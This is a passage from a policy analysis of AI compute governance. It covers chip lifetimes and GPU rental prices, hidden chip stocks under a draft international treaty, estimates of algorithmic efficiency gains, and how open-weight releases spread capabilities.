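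Direct evidence on chip lifetimes is scarce. Epoch AI calls the exact figures controversial, but thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. It doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, since they make little difference while sales grow quickly. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than two years old make up only 16% of all chips ever sold, but at 1.5-fold growth they make up 44%, so lifetimes matter much more. Cloud companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many chips from each year they still run.

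An inspector would also need proof that a missing chip had broken. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would count broken chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Otherwise, a state could report working chips as scrap and hide them.

### What an old chip is worth

Owners may retire a chip that still works if it no longer earns enough. Investors have argued since 2025 about how soon this happens, because it affects cloud companies' profits. Companies depreciate a chip by spreading its cost over the years they expect to use it. At the H100's release price of $34,000, the annual cost is about $5,700 over six years or $11,300 over three, so choosing a longer period makes current profits look higher.

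In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large cloud companies of fraudulently understating their costs by stretching the period over which they depreciate GPUs, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports that some companies favoured a longer period, while others considered roughly three years the most accurate estimate.

Rental prices have since cast doubt on the view that older chips would quickly become worthless. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks the price of one-year H100 contracts. *Какая амортизация GPU?* gives rates from the data company Silicon Data. 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) gives rates from Ornn, a trading platform for computing time. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares completed transactions with advertised rates.

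| Date | Measure | Price of one H100 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | Silicon Data | Just under $2 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 |
| August 2026 | Silicon Data | Nearly $3 |
| 7 September 2026 | Ornn | $3.28 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Completed transactions | $2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Median advertised rate | $3.53 |

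These measures aren't directly comparable, but SemiAnalysis and Silicon Data each show a clear rise. The market is also volatile. Ornn's H100 price rose 22% in the month before 7 September, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that it fell to about 23% below its January level in the first quarter.

The A100, released in 2020, is a better test of how long chips keep their value. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and data from Ornn, reports that A100s cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* puts the increase at 9%. That figure may instead measure how far rents exceeded the level implied by a six-year depreciation schedule, since Asianet Newsable gives 9% as the smallest such gap for any chip. Either way, A100s have held their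 value better than the schedule predicts.

CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has signed contracts into 2029 for Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Even the A100's predecessor, the V100, can run some medium-sized language models.

Owners have little reason to switch off chips that still work. An H100 and its share of the computing and cooling equipment draw about 2 kilowatts. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 20 cents an hour. Rent could fall by about 90% from $2.74 an hour and still cover the electricity, though the operator also has to pay for staff and the building.

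A company short of electricity might still replace its H100s, because hardware like that at Colossus 2 provides about 1.7 times as much computing power per kilowatt. It could then sell the old chips to smaller buyers, which would make them harder to track. The rental market matters even less to a project that can't buy new chips, since it may have no alternative to old ones.

### How limits on production preserve old chips

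Older chips are supposed to lose importance as new ones are produced, so controls that slow production also slow that loss. The 2026 shortage gives some idea of the effect. 정 reports that companies turned to H100s when they couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. A government that limited production would deliberately create a similar shortage.

In September 2026, renting an H100 was no cheaper than renting a newer chip for the same computing power. Ornn's rate for the B200, a Blackwell chip with 2.25 times the H100's peak speed, was $6.75 an hour, or $3.00 per H100-equivalent. The H100 itself was $3.28. The H200 was $4.56, presumably because of its extra memory.

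The investor Tunguz finds evidence of depreciation in the gap between rents for the B200 and the older H200, which widened from $0.28 an hour in November 2025 to $1.80 in 2026. But H200 rents also rose sharply in 2026, so owners had good reason to keep using their H200s.

Growing demand for AI services contributed to higher rents, along with scarcity. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can run on rented hardware, keep older GPUs useful. It finds that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Ornn has a commercial interest in the rental market, but the argument is reasonable, and a limit on new chips wouldn't remove this demand.

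Sastry and colleagues discuss a yearly quota on AI chip production but expect it to raise prices and discourage investment in factories. Their alternative is a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most new advanced chips at market prices and decide when to release them. Manufacturers would therefore still have a reason to expand. In one example, the reserve fills half of each order and holds the other half for at least six months.

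If the reserve held back half of a year's new chips in the 2.5-fold case, the stock in ordinary use would grow from 20 million to 35 million instead of 50 million. After a year, the hidden chips would make up 1.7% of the compute in use rather than 1.2%. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a reserve would not affect access to existing compute.

Scher and colleagues' treaty could make older chips lose importance much more slowly. Its governing council could limit production to what is needed to replace old chips and allow "modest expansion". If governments couldn't monitor production or stop smuggling, the fallback would be to ban all new AI chips. Hidden chips would then lose importance mainly by breaking. Scher and colleagues treat chip sales as a shorter-lived risk than sales of chipmaking equipment, because AI chips are typically used for only a few years. But CoreWeave's A100 contracts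 suggest that chips can remain useful much longer when new ones are scarce.

A government could avoid the problem by registering new chips without limiting their number. The share of unregistered old chips would then keep falling. That would suit a country trying to stay ahead of a rival, but it wouldn't help governments that want to slow AI development, because total compute would keep growing.

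### Why a small share can still be too much

A rival country loses ground as its share of the world's compute falls. If it has 3%, its competitors together have 32 times as much. If its share falls to 0.2%, its competitors have about 500 times as much and can run far more copies of a model or train much larger models.

But a dangerous training run requires a certain amount of compute, not a certain share of the world's total. With all 600,000 hidden H100-equivalents, one developer could do nearly four training runs the size of Grok 4's in 90 days, whether those chips made up 3% of the world's compute or 0.2%. The 25,000 A100s that OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4 amount to only about 8,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.04% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If they all still worked, a developer could repeat that run with them, and better training methods would produce a more capable model.

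Scher and colleagues use this argument to explain why their treaty requires governments to find existing chips. Countries would have 120 days to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and move any that weren't already at a declared site to one. Scher and colleagues expect the smallest of these clusters to be hard to find. They also consider starting with the largest sites, but warn that this would give states more time to hide the rest.

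To prevent a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would need to find about 95% of the 600,000 chips. To prevent a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit the treaty would set, they would need to find more than 99.9%. Making more chips elsewhere would not lower either figure.

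## Will dangerous capabilities go on needing large amounts of compute?

A hidden stock of 600,000 chips matters much less if a dangerous training run needs a million chips than if it needs a hundred. The number needed for any fixed capability is falling because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Widely cited estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute yields, range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. After three years, a training run that now needs a million chips would still need a data centre at the lowest rate, but less than a single server at the highest.

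### How researchers estimate the rate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law that relates a model's error in predicting text to its size and training data:

error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large N and D become, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The researchers then assumed that each year has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, so a newer model performs like an older one that was larger and had more data. In the version that fitted best, the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), a reduction of roughly 3-fold a year.

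This estimate covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is false and could make the estimate too high or too low.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability by test results instead. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale:

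score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The formula lets researchers compare models that never took the same test.

Converting a rise in capability into a saving in compute requires an estimate of how much capability extra compute adds. Suppose better methods raise a model's capability by one point. If ten times the compute would also have added one point, the methods give a 10-fold saving, but if it would have added only half a point, the saving is 100-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a main result of a 6-fold saving a year, with intervals for different families of models running from 2-fold to 50-fold.

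Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, criticises that conversion for relying on just 12 of Meta's Llama models. Scher, who also led the work on MIRI's draft treaty, used a simpler method. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, he recorded the least compute any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that amount fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year. An average weighted towards the scores he trusted most was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

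The results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which shows how sensitive the method is to a few models. One critic suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had inflated the result, because their developers used unusually large amounts of compute. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method exaggerated progress, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on tests.

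For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released two Qwen models seven and a half months apart, and the newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute. That is an efficiency gain of about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model writes far more tokens per answer and costs more to run, so part of the apparent saving in training is a shift to inference.

### Why the estimates disagree

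Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. Scher measures catching up, or how little compute developers need to reproduce a capability that already exists. These developers can learn from the earlier model's outputs, and they know the goal is achievable. Other estimates try to measure the benefit of better methods to a developer at the frontier, who has no stronger model to learn from. A government worried about the spread of an existing capability needs to know how fast others can catch up, so the higher catch-up estimates are more relevant to it, even though they are less precise.

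Similar estimates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of 3-fold to 4-fold a year, one of which comes from the prices companies charge for running models rather than from training compute. Estimates also depend on the chosen target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant, because early models can reach it with a little more compute. With a hard target, almost all the improvement seems to come from algorithms.

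Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Scher's overall guess for catching up is 20-fold, with an interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. These ranges overlap too much to justify basing a policy on a single figure.

### Whether the gains appear only at large scale

Some improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

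Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, they estimate a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be just 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a similar period. Small developers may therefore have gained much less from better algorithms than the usual rates suggest.

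This also makes past rates a poor guide to the future. As developers trained larger transformers, their measured advantage over LSTMs kept growing, even without new inventions. That growth doesn't help someone trying to match an existing transformer with less compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that mixture-of-experts models appear to improve by about 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM, but not at all if it is an ordinary transformer. Scher's estimate largely avoids this problem because it follows fixed scores among models from 2023 onwards, when transformers were already standard.

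The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large runs depend on a very long extrapolation. They also didn't test better data, which may matter more than better designs. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that it does, but notes that changes in design have begun to contribute more.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this by training models on combinations of typical public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Data and designs together improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per run and left out synthetic data, so they probably missed some gains that frontier developers get. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small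 models more than large ones.

### What three years could do

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, which is the output of 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. The table shows how much compute it would take after three years of steady improvement, along with a past training run of about the same size.

| Improvement per year | Compute needed | H100s for a 90-day run | Similar past run |
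|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,200 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 150 | Covenant-72B |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 8 | Pluralis-8B |

If the compute requirement fell 3-fold a year, the run would still exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and the chips would cost about $40 million at the H100's release price. At 6-fold, the run would fit under the limit and match the one that Covenant-72B's participants completed over the internet. At 16-fold, it would need a single server with about $270,000 of chips, and the owner could keep that server outside the treaty's monitored sites. The requirement would fall to 16 H100s, the most the treaty allows at an unmonitored site, after about seven years at 3-fold, just over four at 6-fold and less than three at 16-fold.

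Progress can't continue at a steady rate indefinitely. If the compute needed fell 16-fold a year for six years, one H100 could finish in about four hours a training run that now takes 32,000 of them 90 days. Progress may slow well before then. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from the same collection of web pages, and developers can improve a fixed collection only so far. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute could slow the discovery of better methods, since some methods show their full value only in large runs.

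Progress could also speed up if AI systems took over much of the research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow such an acceleration but not prevent it. Epoch AI's essay predicts that progress will speed up but tentatively concludes that a lack of compute would prevent a runaway acceleration, though it acknowledges that the evidence for this bottleneck is weak.

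Tracking specific dangerous capabilities instead of general test scores would give a better forecast. Each year, evaluators could give new models the same unpublished test of a skill such as attacking software, then record the smallest amount of training compute used by any model that passed. They would also need to record how much compute each model used during the test, because a model might pass with less training compute by using more at inference.

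### Leading and catching up

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips, which lower the cost of training. More developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level with the same money (the performance effect). The cost of training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

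Suppose a leader has 100 times as much compute as a follower and both have the same methods. If algorithms improve 6-fold a year, the follower can match the leader's present model in about two and a half years. At 3-fold it takes just over four years, and at 16-fold about 20 months. By then the leader can use the new methods with 100 times as much compute to train a better model. If the leader has also bought more chips, its advantage is larger, but the follower still matches the older model on the same date.

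Access to compute can therefore go on determining who leads in AI long after it stops determining who can reach a fixed level of capability. That is enough for a government that only needs to stay ahead of a rival, but not for one trying to keep everyone from using AI to design a pathogen.

Pilz and colleagues point out that even the relative advantage shrinks once performance approaches a ceiling, because the leader gains little from further progress and followers can catch up completely. This happened in reading handwritten digits, where models passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. But leaders increasingly keep their methods secret, so a follower may have to wait longer than in the earlier example.

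### What DeepSeek's models show

Both sides of the argument cite DeepSeek. Winter and Bullock use its low training cost to argue that fixed thresholds soon become outdated, while Heim thinks the United States keeps its advantage through larger total compute. These conclusions can both be true, because Winter and Bullock's is about a fixed level of capability and Heim's is about the gap between countries.

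DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, shows how large the savings can be. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of GPT-4's. It scored 65.9 on the index Scher used, while GPT-4 scored 21.5. However, the index favours recent models because it includes tasks that few developers trained for in 2023.

Grok 4 had passed 65 on the same index less than three months earlier, with about 130 times as much compute. New ideas from such a short period can't explain most of that difference. xAI had probably used far more compute than it needed, since according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute.

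Epoch AI suggests that distillation may also have helped DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's earlier o1 model within months. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the larger model's training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, and distillation doesn't by itself let a developer surpass it. To the extent that DeepSeek relied on distillation, its low costs show how cheaply others can follow a frontier run, but they don't show that frontier runs have become unnecessary.

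Scher used V3.2-Exp to predict that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP of compute, or 61 H100s for 90 days. His critic predicted 3 × 10^23. Both expected the compute needed for that score to fall more than 10-fold in a year. Checking the forecast requires reliable compute estimates and scores on the 2025 version of the index.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips for inference, which suggests that cheaper training hasn't removed the need for compute to serve many users. That need supports Heim's view of national advantage, but it doesn't protect against a small group that needs to run only a few copies of a model.

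### When someone releases the weights

Followers needn't train a model at all if a developer publishes one that is good enough. Suppose the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months, a rough figure for 2026. In that time, algorithmic progress of 6-fold a year would reduce the 32,000 chips in the example only to about 18,000, and progress of 16-fold a year to about 13,000. Over a period this short, publication spreads a capability far more than better algorithms do, because users then need only enough chips to run the model.

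A developer still has to train the open-weight model, and a government with authority over that developer could require tests before release or forbid publication. This approach would need every country whose companies can train such a model to cooperate. The average lag may also be misleading for a particular danger, since an open-weight model can trail on general tests and still be good at attacking software, as GLM 5.3 was in the Firefox test.

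### Whether a head start is enough for defence

Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to discover most dangerous capabilities first, and suggest preparing before those capabilities spread. In cybersecurity, a leading developer could use its model to find weaknesses before attackers with lesser models do. Even if attackers had an equally good model, the developer could run many more copies of its own.

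A better model helps defenders only if its developer recognises the danger before releasing it, and some abilities become apparent only after many people have used the model. The developer then has to tell the government and the companies that can fix the problem, and give defenders access. Those companies must write the fixes and get users to install them. If the developer spends two months testing and a comparable open-weight model appears after four, everyone else has two months to respond, and a hospital that updates its equipment once a year would still be exposed.

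For some dangers, no realistic head start may be enough. For example, Pilz and colleagues note that a model that predicts how proteins behave may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker model. They recommend that governments watch for such capabilities and prepare ways to restrict their spread. Compute controls could delay the first training run and limit who can repeat it, but once a model is released, governments would have to rely on other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling treatments.
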